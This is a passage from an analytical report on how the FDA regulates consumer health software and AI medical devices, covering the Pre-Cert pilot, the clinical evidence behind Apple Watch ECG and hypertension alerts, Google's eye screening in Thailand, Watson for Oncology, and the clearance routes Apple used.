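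The FDA also could not require participants to provide any information the law did not already require. The companies volunteered a lot of information, but each supplied what it happened to collect, and the agency struggled to turn this into a method it could repeat elsewhere.

The FDA concluded that the model was impractical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Congress could allow a larger trial, let the agency demand standard data, and create a route with rules only for certified companies.

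Another difficulty, which a new law wouldn't remove, was that the appraisals could not replace enough of the product review. The FDA found that they could not substitute for checking the clinical performance and cybersecurity of all moderate-risk devices. It wasn't ready to name even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Lenz thought the pilot might have confirmed that class II devices need review before sale even when their makers have excellent procedures. This seems right, because a well-run company can still be wrong about medicine. However, appraisals might have shortened the reviews by letting reviewers concentrate on the clinical and security data.

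### The critics and the FDA's defence

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA in October 2018 with concerns about Pre-Cert. The agency replied the following June that the program was critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field. The senators were not satisfied, and more than a year after their first letter they sent another with 18 detailed questions, according to MedTech Dive. They asked about the appraisals, whether De Novo was a proper legal basis for the pilot, and whether data from products in use would reveal problems.

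Medtech Insight's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that a medical technology group also raised a legal objection in 2018. The group argued that the FDA should have to get approval from Congress before launching the scheme. The agency said at the time that it was designing Pre-Cert to fit within its existing powers.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device companies, had warned the FDA for years that it lacked the authority. When the final report came out, he told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted time and resources on something it should have known was not feasible. He also blamed the industry for encouraging it. Another concern was that appraisals favour companies with a long record over start-ups with a good product but no history. Thompson called such newcomers essential.

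Thompson suspected that the FDA wanted company data partly to publish it and embarrass firms into improving. He also feared that the agency would ask Congress for "unbridled power". But publishing defect rates might help patients, who otherwise have little idea which companies make reliable software.

The FDA's best defence was that no product reached patients through Pre-Cert, because every application in the tests still went through ordinary review. The agency had also said in 2019 that one purpose of the pilot was to find out whether it needed new powers. Many companies supported the effort, and participants were still largely positive at a 2022 conference, according to RAPS's *MedCon* (2022).

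This defence answers the worry that the pilot endangered patients, but it doesn't fully answer Thompson. In its January 2019 test plan, the FDA envisaged a new law before certified companies could take lower-risk products straight to market, so it knew early on that it could not deliver the most attractive part of the scheme alone. Congress would need to know which parts of a review are about the company and which are about the product before writing a law. The FDA did learn this, but five years was a long time to spend on it.

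### Whether anyone has revived the idea

The FDA has not restarted Pre-Cert. In July 2026 its web page, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still listed the pilot as complete and said that a new approach would require legislation, which suggests Congress had not passed any. Change control plans, which let a company get permission in advance for some future changes, now meet part of the need.

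Under the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, manufacturers would still have to evaluate each finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The discussion paper borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, which sounds a little like certification. One of its proposals also resembles Pre-Cert, under which the FDA had planned to store appraisal records for reuse. The developer of a general-purpose model could voluntarily file information about it with the FDA once, and device makers could then refer to that file in their own applications, with the developer's permission.

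Under a newer pilot, TEMPO, the FDA can let a manufacturer supply a digital device to patients in a Medicare payment experiment before authorising it for that use, provided the device poses no serious risk. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the agency plans to accept up to ten American manufacturers in each of four areas of care, including diabetes and chronic pain. They must share data with the agency and apply for authorisation. Like Pre-Cert, TEMPO relies more on evidence from actual use, but its exception is temporary and covers only a particular device, so participants get no general permission to release other products.

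Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when Pre-Cert began, has called on Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The rules would cover hospitals' own models, so they would not give Apple or Google a company-wide certificate.

Officials say the next agreement on the fees that device makers pay to the FDA will focus on more consistent reviews and domestic priorities, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. The agreement could have been an opportunity to bring Pre-Cert back, since Congress has to renew the fee law periodically.

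The FDA's final report lists the practices and measures it found useful, and Lenz suggests adopting them could make ordinary reviews smoother. A software team building its first quality system could start with that list, which is free and uses terms its engineers already know.

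## Producing clinical evidence

A company with an excellent quality system still has to test its product on people. If the product warns of a disease, the company has four questions to answer, in this order:

- Does the sensor measure correctly?
- Does the algorithm classify the measurements correctly?
- Do users understand the result?
- Does anyone's health improve?

A product can fail at any of these points. A watch could record every heartbeat accurately, but its algorithm might mistake harmless extra beats for atrial fibrillation. If the algorithm is right, the user might still take "inconclusive" to mean "healthy". Even a user who understands a correct warning and sees a doctor might gain nothing, for instance because the doctor would have found the problem at the next check-up.

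Showing that a device improves health costs more than showing that it is accurate. Engineers can test a sensor in a few weeks, but a company might have to follow many thousands of people for years to learn whether the sensor's warnings prevent strokes. The FDA rarely asks for such long studies of moderate-risk devices, so technology companies have mostly studied whether their devices are accurate and whether users understand them.

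### Apple's electrocardiogram study

Apple's ECG app records the heart's electrical activity for 30 seconds while the user holds a finger on the crown of the watch, then reports atrial fibrillation, sinus rhythm (the normal one) or an inconclusive result. The FDA's 2018 summary of the evidence, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a study of 602 people at five sites. About half were in atrial fibrillation when they enrolled, and the others were supposed to have no history of it. Staff coached each person on posture and grip, had them rest for five minutes, then recorded their heart rhythm simultaneously with the watch and a 12-lead ECG, the standard hospital test. Three cardiologists classified the recordings independently, and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

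To check the signal itself, technicians laid the watch's trace over the matching hospital trace for 126 participants. The two looked equivalent in 125 cases. The FDA was still cautious, because a comparison by eye could not establish that the watch's trace was good enough for diagnosis.

The table shows how the algorithm did on people whose hospital ECG showed either atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm.

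| App's result | Atrial fibrillation on hospital ECG | Normal rhythm on hospital ECG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atrial fibrillation | 236 | 1 |
| Sinus rhythm | 4 | 238 |
| Unclassified | 7 | 6 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 277 | 263 |

Apple's headline figures use only the top two rows. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, was 236 out of 240, or 98.3%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, was 238 out of 239, or 99.6%. The study plan allowed Apple to leave out recordings that the app could not classify. With those recordings included, the app correctly classified 85.2% of the people with atrial fibrillation and 90.5% of those with a normal rhythm. Another 46 participants had no app result, mostly because of technical faults or because they should not have been in the study.

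Leaving out the inconclusive recordings is defensible, since an inconclusive result is not a wrong one and the user can try again. But the participants were coached and rested first, and a frightened person alone at home may get more unreadable recordings than they did. The version in the study also classed any recording with a heart rate above 120 as inconclusive, even in atrial fibrillation, so some people with the most alarming symptoms would have got no answer.

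The 99.6% specificity is uncertain because it rests on a single error among 239 people. The FDA's summary gives 97.7% as the lower limit of the plausible range. If 1% of the people who take a recording are in atrial fibrillation, about 71% of the app's atrial fibrillation results will be right at a specificity of 99.6%, but only about 30% at 97.7%. A study of a few hundred volunteers can't show a company which figure is closer to the truth before it offers the app to millions of people.

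Apple tested how well 50 people understood its app. The participants included people with and without diagnosed atrial fibrillation, and a group aged 65 and over. The critical errors were misunderstandings that could stop someone from seeking care. The FDA then wrote this kind of test into the special controls, so later makers of similar apps must also run one.

Independent studies of the ECG app in patients have been limited, according to *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*. In one study it cites, of 50 people recovering from heart surgery, the app had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 100%, but the study took place in a controlled setting and excluded people with chronic arrhythmias. The paper describes a randomised trial in which patients used the watch to monitor themselves after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, although the app's original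 label excluded people already diagnosed with the condition.

### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

The ECG app works only when the user takes a recording. Another Apple feature checks the pulse in the background with the watch's optical sensor and notifies the user if it seems irregular. Stanford University tested this feature in the Apple Heart Study, which Apple paid for. Participants enrolled through an iPhone app and never visited a clinic, which helps explain how the study recruited 419,297 people in eight months. Anyone who received a notification was offered a video consultation and then an ECG patch by post, to wear for up to a week. Fitbit, now part of Google, ran a very similar study with 455,699 people.

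Apple and Fitbit set different thresholds for notifying users of an irregular pulse, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. Apple's software checked the pulse intermittently and notified the user if five out of six one-minute readings within 48 hours were irregular. Fitbit's software monitored the pulse more continuously and notified the user after at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

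| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Notified | 2,161 (0.5%) | 4,728 (1%) |
| Notified, aged 65 and over | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Returned a usable patch | 450 (21% of those notified) | 1,057 (22% of those notified) |
| Atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 (34% of usable patches) | 340 (32% of usable patches) |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 98% |

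The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Apple's was 84%, although only 34% of the patches showed atrial fibrillation. The figures differ because early atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, as heart rhythm societies note in the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021). The episode might have ended before the patch arrived in the post, so a clean patch did not prove that the notification had been false. The researchers therefore calculated the predictive value from people who received another notification while wearing the patch. In Apple's study, 72 of these 86 people were in atrial fibrillation at that moment, and in Fitbit's, 221 of 225 were.

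So 84% is a fair measure of whether the watch was right at a given moment, but it is easy to misread. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, a review of the field, takes it to mean that 84% of notifications correctly identified atrial fibrillation. The 86 people were probably unusual, since anyone who gets a second notification within a week is likely to have more frequent episodes than someone who gets only one in four months. The true share among everyone notified could be well below 84%, and it could also be well above 34%.

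Dropout makes it impossible to be more precise. Nearly four in five of the people notified never supplied a usable ECG, and in Apple's study fewer than half even had the video consultation. Some may have gone to their own doctor, while others may have felt fine and ignored the message, and the disease was probably more common in one group than the other. Remote enrolment made the study cheap and very large, but it also made dropping out easy.

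Neither study was designed to find missed cases. The researchers sent patches only to people who had received a notification, so nobody knows how many of the other 417,000 people in Apple's study had atrial fibrillation. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* says smartwatches' sensitivity for the condition in different populations is unknown. Most participants were also at low risk, with an average age of 41 in Apple's study.

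Results from a different product suggest that alerts can often be wrong when people test themselves repeatedly. In Japan, 3,820 people with high blood pressure used a home ECG monitor from Omron, an established device maker, for three months. According to *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 1,700 of them had at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, but doctors who examined the recordings confirmed it in only 220 of those 1,700 (13%). The group was much older than Apple's, so one would expect a larger share of the alerts to be right.

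### Apple's hypertension alerts

In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns of possible hypertension. Unlike WHOOP's band, it never displays a blood pressure reading. About every two hours, if the wearer is sitting still, the watch's optical sensor records the pulse signal for a minute. A machine learning model scores each recording for signs of hypertension. The software averages the scores over 30 days, excluding any from sleep, and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

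Apple trained the model on unlabelled recordings from more than 86,000 people, then on recordings from about 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home, according to the FDA's summary (2025). For the main trial, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and took their blood pressure twice a day with an ordinary arm cuff. Apple counted people as hypertensive if their average reading was at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower.

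Apple analysed 1,863 of the participants, since most of the others had not supplied enough data. The feature alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%.

The feature does better on serious cases. In its own paper on the trial, Apple (2025) reports that the feature alerted 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe kind, but only 30% of those with stage 1. Of the 99 people who got false alerts, 53 had blood pressure above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension. Apple argues that they too may benefit from talking to a doctor, which is reasonable.

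Apple's demographic breakdown implies that the analysis lost about 30% of the Black participants, compared with 16% of participants overall. But the breakdown contains at least one mistake, because its figures for sex would mean that Apple analysed about 1,015 women after enrolling only 961.

### Working out what an alert means

Sensitivity and specificity describe the test, but somebody whose watch has just sent an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common the condition is among the people using the feature:

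Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same calculation is easier to follow as counts of people. In Apple's trial, 31.4% of those analysed had hypertension, or 314 in every 1,000. The feature alerts 129 (41.2%) of those 314 people, and wrongly alerts 53 (7.7%) of the 686 without hypertension. The second column repeats the calculation for a group in which 15% have hypertension.

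| Per 1,000 people | 31.4% have hypertension | 15% have hypertension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts | 129 | 62 |
| Missed cases | 185 | 88 |
| False alerts | 53 | 65 |
| Healthy and not alerted | 633 | 785 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 71% | 49% |
| Share of unalerted people with hypertension | 23% | 10% |

The watch and the software are the same in both columns. When fewer wearers have hypertension, the share of alerts that are correct falls from most to about half, because more healthy people can receive false ones. The absence of an alert becomes more reassuring. A company can therefore raise the predictive value of its alerts without improving its product, by testing it on people who are more likely to be ill. Apple did recruit some participants because they were at risk of hypertension, and readers of any such study should check whether the prevalence among participants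 resembles that among eventual customers.

False alerts also build up over time, because the feature starts again every 30 days. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six of these periods, spread over two years. After adjustment for differences from the main trial, about 14% had received a false alert, compared with 8% after one period. Repeated checks may well catch more real cases too, but the FDA's summary gives no long-term figure for sensitivity.

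### The JAMA analysis and the case for partial detection

On 9 February 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an analysis by Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania, Adam Bress of the University of Utah, and colleagues. They applied the trial's sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey to estimate what would happen if every eligible American used the feature. The survey data covered 3,983 people, representing 127 million adults, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. Overall, they estimated that 69% of alerts would be right, so Apple's recruitment seems not to have distorted the predictive value much. But they also estimated that 21% of the people who got no alert would have hypertension.

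The estimates varied a lot between groups, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026).

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

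A 65-year-old man whose watch has given no alert for a month still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension. The figures in the table are estimates, and they seem to assume that the feature works equally well in every group. In Apple's trial, it caught a larger share of cases among people over 60 but also gave them more false alerts. For older people, the absence of an alert is therefore probably somewhat stronger evidence against hypertension than the table suggests, and an alert is probably somewhat weaker evidence for it.

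Before the analysis appeared, Apple had argued that the feature needs no effort from the user and that about half of the world's adults with hypertension don't know they have it. Apple does not present the feature as a screening test, and it tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. The company expected to find more than a million undiagnosed cases in the first year, according to Medical Economics (2025). If nobody would otherwise check, finding 41% of cases is better than finding none. Bress partly agrees, and says it is a good thing if the alerts lead people to see a doctor and have their blood pressure measured with a proper cuff.

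For some users, the alternative to relying on the watch is a blood pressure check at a doctor's office. In a 2023 study, careful measurement there found 71% of undiagnosed cases. Cohen told Healthcare Brew's *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* (2026) that she has met several patients who responded to a diagnosis with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" The feature probably does the most good for people who rarely see a doctor, and could harm those who stop getting checked because their watch hasn't alerted them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop.

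Cohen also disagrees with Apple's decision to avoid false alerts by setting a high threshold, which meant missing more cases. For hypertension, she thinks it is better to accept more false alerts and miss fewer cases. A false alarm about cancer can lead to expensive and unpleasant tests, but a false alarm about blood pressure leads to a blood pressure check, which most adults are overdue for anyway.

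Caspian Kuma Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, takes nearly the opposite view in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* Folmsbee imagines 10 million users, 20% of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 people with the condition and wrongly alert 640,000 without it, and all 1.46 million would compete for already scarce appointments. On this view, the watch's exact accuracy hardly matters, because clinics have no room for the patients. Folmsbee also complains that Apple's paper leaves out much that a journal would have required, such as how Apple found its participants.

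Cohen has the better argument about an individual patient, since anyone can check an alert with a home cuff before booking an appointment. The alert encourages users to measure their blood pressure for seven days, as the family doctor Kenny Lin (2026) points out in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. Folmsbee's worry about capacity is still serious for clinics in poor areas, where more people have hypertension and fewer can get an appointment.

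Apple is unusually well placed to settle the argument. It could offer the feature to a random half of willing users and compare the two groups' diagnoses and cuff readings a year later. Technology companies routinely run this kind of experiment on details such as button colours. The results would reflect false reassurance as well as correct alerts, and would come much closer to measuring health than anything Apple has published about the feature.

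### Google's eye screening in Thailand

All of Apple's trials tested the product on volunteers who had agreed to follow instructions. Google, by contrast, saw how its algorithm worked in busy clinics. The algorithm checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if not treated in time. In laboratory tests, it had done about as well as eye specialists.

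Thailand was a sensible place to use Google's system for reading eye photographs, because the country had millions of people with diabetes and only a couple of hundred retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic. Google's own researchers watched nurses use it at 11 clinics between late 2018 and mid-2019, and they published a frank account in 2020.

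The main problem was poor image quality. To avoid mistakes, Google had designed the system to reject any image that was not clear enough, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken properly, so many pictures were dim or blurred. When the system rejected a picture, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if she could see nothing wrong with the eye. For many patients this meant a long journey and a lost day's pay.

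Slow internet connections caused delays too, since each picture had to go to the cloud for analysis. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. Some nurses began to discourage patients from joining the study because they expected it to cause the patients needless trouble.

This is the same problem as the unreadable recordings in Apple's ECG study, but with worse consequences. A watch owner can sit down and try again for free, but in Thailand, a feature that made the algorithm safer in theory left patients to bear the consequences of every poor image. Google could not have discovered this from stored photographs, however many it had, because the people who compile them usually remove the bad ones.

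Google and its Thai partners then changed how the clinics worked and ran a larger study in the national screening programme, published in 2022. Among 7,651 patients, the system caught 91% of those with sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists reading the same pictures caught 85%, with about the same specificity. In 2024 Google licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India, aiming to provide six million free screenings over ten years. The project recovered because Google studied its own bad launch and published what it found. Neither study was designed to measure whether fewer people have gone blind.

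### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold its cancer software, Watson for Oncology, before gathering clinical evidence on it. The Watson system had become famous in 2011 for beating human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson for Oncology was supposed to read a cancer patient's record and rank the possible treatments. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries, including India, China and South Korea.

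Much of the research on IBM's Watson measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite two of the worst results, 33% agreement in Denmark and 12% for stomach cancer in China. They describe Watson as FDA-cleared, which appears to be a mistake, because IBM treated it as decision support that needed no clearance.

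In the Chinese study, Watson agreed with doctors on 96% of ovarian cancer cases. It agreed less often on stomach cancer, probably in part because local drugs and treatment habits differed. Low agreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, because nobody could tell from the study who was right when it disagreed with the doctors. A hospital also had little reason to buy a product that always agreed with its doctors. To show that Watson was worth having, IBM would have needed to compare patients treated with and without its help, and see which group lived longer or suffered less. It had published no such trial when hospitals were signing contracts.

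The New York doctors had trained the system largely on made-up patients, so its advice reflected the preferences of one wealthy hospital. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. One was to give a patient who was already bleeding a drug that can cause severe bleeding. This was apparently a test case, and the documents did not describe harm to any real patient.

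IBM later dropped the product. In 2022 it sold most of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Google's algorithm had measurable accuracy from the start, and a team could fix the clinics' problems. IBM had no comparable result to show customers when they lost confidence.

### How many AI devices have outcome trials

Apple and Google have published more evidence than most makers of medical AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials linked to any of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

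| Evidence | Devices | Share of all devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted results in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients from the start of the study. Patient-centred outcomes are those that matter directly to patients, such as survival, strokes, hospital readmissions or the ability to live independently. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy rather than these outcomes, and nine had fewer than 100 participants. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, and anaesthesiology had 22 devices and no trials.

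The count probably understates the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, which date from the time of clearance. They could easily have missed a hospital's test of a product two years later, or a company study that nobody registered. The figures are also inconsistent, since the paper's breakdown lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. The researchers did not count trials of ordinary devices in the same way, so it is unclear whether the evidence for AI devices is any worse.

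Some of these devices also have little need for an outcome trial. If software only sharpens a scan or measures the width of an artery, it may be enough to show that the image or measurement is accurate. The case for a trial is much stronger when software determines who gets a warning or which patients a doctor sees first. Even if the true number were ten times higher, though, companies would have tested only about 2% of authorised AI devices for their effect on patients.

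Companies have understandable reasons for this. Investors reward FDA clearance, and insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not it has been shown to help anyone. A company may also replace its software before a large trial produces results. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a study of at least 500 patients in real clinics around the time of clearance, followed by an outcome trial of at least 2,000. That seems right for a product like Watson, but it would be a heavy burden for software that measures an artery. The paper doesn't specify in detail which devices should be exempt.

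Hospitals can find some failures themselves if they look for them. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, supplied a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to more than half of American hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. In November 2026 ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety, said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform after hospitals install them (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part, and in the meantime it advises buyers to decide how they will notice a failure and who has the authority to switch the device off.

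## Getting a product cleared

After gathering its evidence, a company still has to decide what to submit to the regulator. The maker of a hospital scanner submits the scanner, but the choice is harder for a company whose watch also plays music and takes phone calls. Apple found a solution that Samsung and Google have since adopted.

### An app beside the watch

In 2015, the year the first Apple Watch went on sale, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that he didn't want to put the watch through the FDA's process because "the cycles are too long" and it would hold back innovation. But he said he wouldn't mind submitting "something adjacent to the watch", maybe an app. Dolan, in *Apple CEO strongly hints at plans for an FDA regulated app*, took this as the first sure sign that Apple would make a regulated product of its own, and speculated that it might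 be a watch strap with medical sensors. AliveCor released a strap like that in 2017, but Apple chose to make an app.

Apple seems to have considered a more medical watch first. Dolan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the early plans included sensors for ECGs, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The blood pressure and blood oxygen sensors gave inconsistent readings and raised concerns at the FDA.

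Cook's worry about timing was reasonable, since Apple releases a new watch almost every September. If the watch itself were a medical device, Apple would have to test and document a new battery or radio as a design change under device rules, and some changes could require a new 510(k).

In Apple's applications to the FDA, only the software is the medical device. The ECG app is a "software-only mobile medical application", while the watch is "a general purpose computing platform", like a laptop. Apple therefore needs the FDA's permission for the app but not for the watch.

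The FDA still looks at the watch where it could affect the app. Its *De Novo Classification Request for Sleep Apnea Feature* describes how the agency applied its 2020 guidance on products with several functions to an app for Samsung watches. Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Samsung listed the risks that everything else on the watch and phone posed to the app, and concluded they were minimal. Because the app relies on blood oxygen readings from the watch, Samsung also compared those readings with measurements of arterial blood in people with various skin tones. It gave the FDA specifications for the connection between the watch and the app, so that the app would keep working over time.

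For its ECG app, Apple could use an electrical safety standard for audio, video and computer equipment, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics. Apple tested the recording of heart signals against a standard for portable ECG machines.

Treating the watch as a general purpose computer makes sense for safety, because the FDA can examine whatever might spoil a reading without reviewing unrelated parts such as the loudspeaker. The label is a little artificial, though, since an ordinary computer has no electrodes for taking ECGs. The arrangement particularly suits a company that makes both the watch and the app. If Apple's engineers change how the watch filters the pulse signal, they can test the effect on the medical apps before releasing the update, whereas an outside app maker might first hear of the change from its customers.

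### The two requests of 2018

Apple found no suitable predicate for its first two heart features, so it used the De Novo route.

| | Irregular rhythm notifications | ECG app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA received the request | 9 August 2018 | 14 August 2018 |
| FDA granted it | 11 September 2018 | 11 September 2018 |
| Days of review | 33 | 28 |
| How it works | Checks the pulse in the background | Records for 30 seconds when the user asks |
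| Who should not use it | Under-22s and people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | The same groups, and people with other known arrhythmias |
| What it cannot do | Report every episode, or show that the user is healthy | Detect heart attacks, or replace a doctor's diagnosis |

The age limit reflects device law, which defines a child as anyone under 22. Apple had submitted no evidence to support use by younger people.

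The FDA wrote special controls with each decision. These require the maker to test the algorithm on people and analyse what could go wrong with the software. The maker must also show that customers can use the product from its instructions alone, understand the result and know when to see a doctor. For an ECG app, it must also show that the trace is good enough to display and analyse. Neither set of controls includes a minimum accuracy, so the FDA decides case by case how many errors are acceptable.

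The FDA reviewed Apple's De Novo requests in 28 and 33 days, well under the 120 days the law allows. But the count starts only when a request arrives, and by then the agency already knew these products. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, and Jeff Shuren, the head of its device centre, said that the FDA "worked closely with the company" while Apple developed and tested them, according to *Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation* (Mulero, 2018).

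The FDA (2018) file on the rhythm feature also shows that Apple had done much of the work before submitting its request. It includes a clinical report dated 7 August, two days before the FDA received the request and nearly three years after Cook's interview. The report used data from people who enrolled in the Apple Heart Study between 30 November 2017 and 22 June 2018 and agreed to have their data included in a regulatory submission. Collecting the evidence for the 33-day review therefore took almost seven months.

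The timing was convenient for Apple, which unveiled its new watch the day after the decisions. The FDA also had reasons to want a success. Apple was in the agency's Pre-Cert pilot, and Miessler's *FDA Highlights Mobile App Innovation, Cites De Novo Reviews* reported that Gottlieb and Shuren mentioned the decisions alongside the FDA's other efforts to promote digital health. None of this shows that the FDA lowered its standards. Any company can ask for advice before filing, though a small one may struggle to get as much.

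Apple's later experience is a good reason not to plan around 28 days. A new version of its ECG app took 122 days in 2020, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, even though the agency had already authorised the original. Samsung's first ECG app took 95 days that year (RegDataLab's *510(k) K201168*). But in September 2023, the FDA took seven days to clear CorVista's software for detecting coronary artery disease. The public database doesn't give a reason for the difference.

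Clearance letters are also a poor source for review times, because the date of receipt they give may be that of the company's latest submission, not its first. Going by its letter, the review of Fitbit's rhythm feature took 30 days in 2022. But the original application arrived on 30 July 2021, so the review took 252 days (RegDataLab's *510(k) K212372*).

### The hypertension alerts and their predicate

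Apple used the 510(k) process for its hypertension alerts. The FDA received the application on 21 February 2025 and cleared the feature on 11 September, 202 days later. It is unclear how much of that time the agency spent waiting for answers from Apple.

Apple chose Viz HCM as its predicate. This hospital program, from the American company Viz.ai, checks ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Viz.ai had applied through the De Novo route in January 2023, and FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls for the new device type.

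| | Apple's hypertension alerts | Viz HCM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Pulse signals from a watch | 12-lead ECG |
| Who gets the result | The wearer | A clinician |
| When it works | In the background, over 30 days | On demand |
| How it is available | Over the counter | By prescription |
| Sensitivity | 41.2% | 68.4% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 99.1% |

Apple argued that the two products have the same intended use. Both analyse non-invasive measurements to identify people who may have one particular cardiovascular condition, and diagnosis requires further tests. The FDA accepted that the differences between the products raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

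This comparison has some merit, because the FDA had defined the device type broadly, without naming a disease or a sensor. The special controls also address the main danger of Apple's feature, which is false reassurance. A maker must warn users not to skip further checks just because the product found nothing. It must also test whether the intended users misunderstand the result, in the setting where they will use the product. Apple had to run that test with ordinary people, whereas Viz.ai could use 16 clinicians.

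However, the official definition covers software that uses measurements taken "as part of routine medical care". Apple's comparison closely follows the definition but leaves out those words, and somebody using a watch at home is not receiving medical care. This looks very much like a new question of safety, because there may be no clinician involved when the watch misses a case, whereas a patient whose case Viz HCM misses is already in contact with a clinician who may notice other signs.

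The reasoning behind the Viz decision doesn't apply well to hypertension either. The FDA tolerated many false positives because hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is hard to diagnose and the program could find it in people without symptoms. Hypertension also often has no symptoms, but anyone with a cheap blood pressure cuff can check for it.

Apple's own rhythm notifications use the same optical sensor, run in the background and go directly to the wearer, but their device type covers only irregular heart rhythms. The FDA doesn't let an applicant take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another, so Apple could not have cited them for their technology alone. The better alternative was probably a De Novo request, which would have let the FDA write special controls for hypertension alerts at home, perhaps with a minimum sensitivity.

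The Viz controls contain no such minimum, and an applicant has to justify its own performance goals. The FDA's summary says that Apple exceeded its goals but does not state them. Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) published them in its *Review Summary* (2026). The goals were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so a hypertension feature that missed two-thirds of cases could have met Apple's sensitivity goal. The goals for the ECG app had been 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

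Apple's choice of Viz HCM as the predicate was legally defensible, but the resemblance between the two products is very weak evidence that Apple's alerts are safe. Evidence of safety had to come from Apple's own trial. The FDA also seems to have reconsidered grouping the two products, because the day after the clearance it gave Apple's feature a new product code "to better categorize your device technology".

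Apple announced its hypertension alerts before the FDA had cleared them. Medical Economics' *The newest Apple Watch will flag possible hypertension, pending FDA clearance* (2025) appeared on 10 September, a day before the FDA's decision, and reported that Apple expected clearance that month. Apple had done the same a year earlier with its sleep apnoea feature, which it presented on 9 September 2024. Clearance came on the 13th, just in time for the new watch's release, as AppleInsider's *FDA approves Apple Watch sleep apnea detection & notification* noted.

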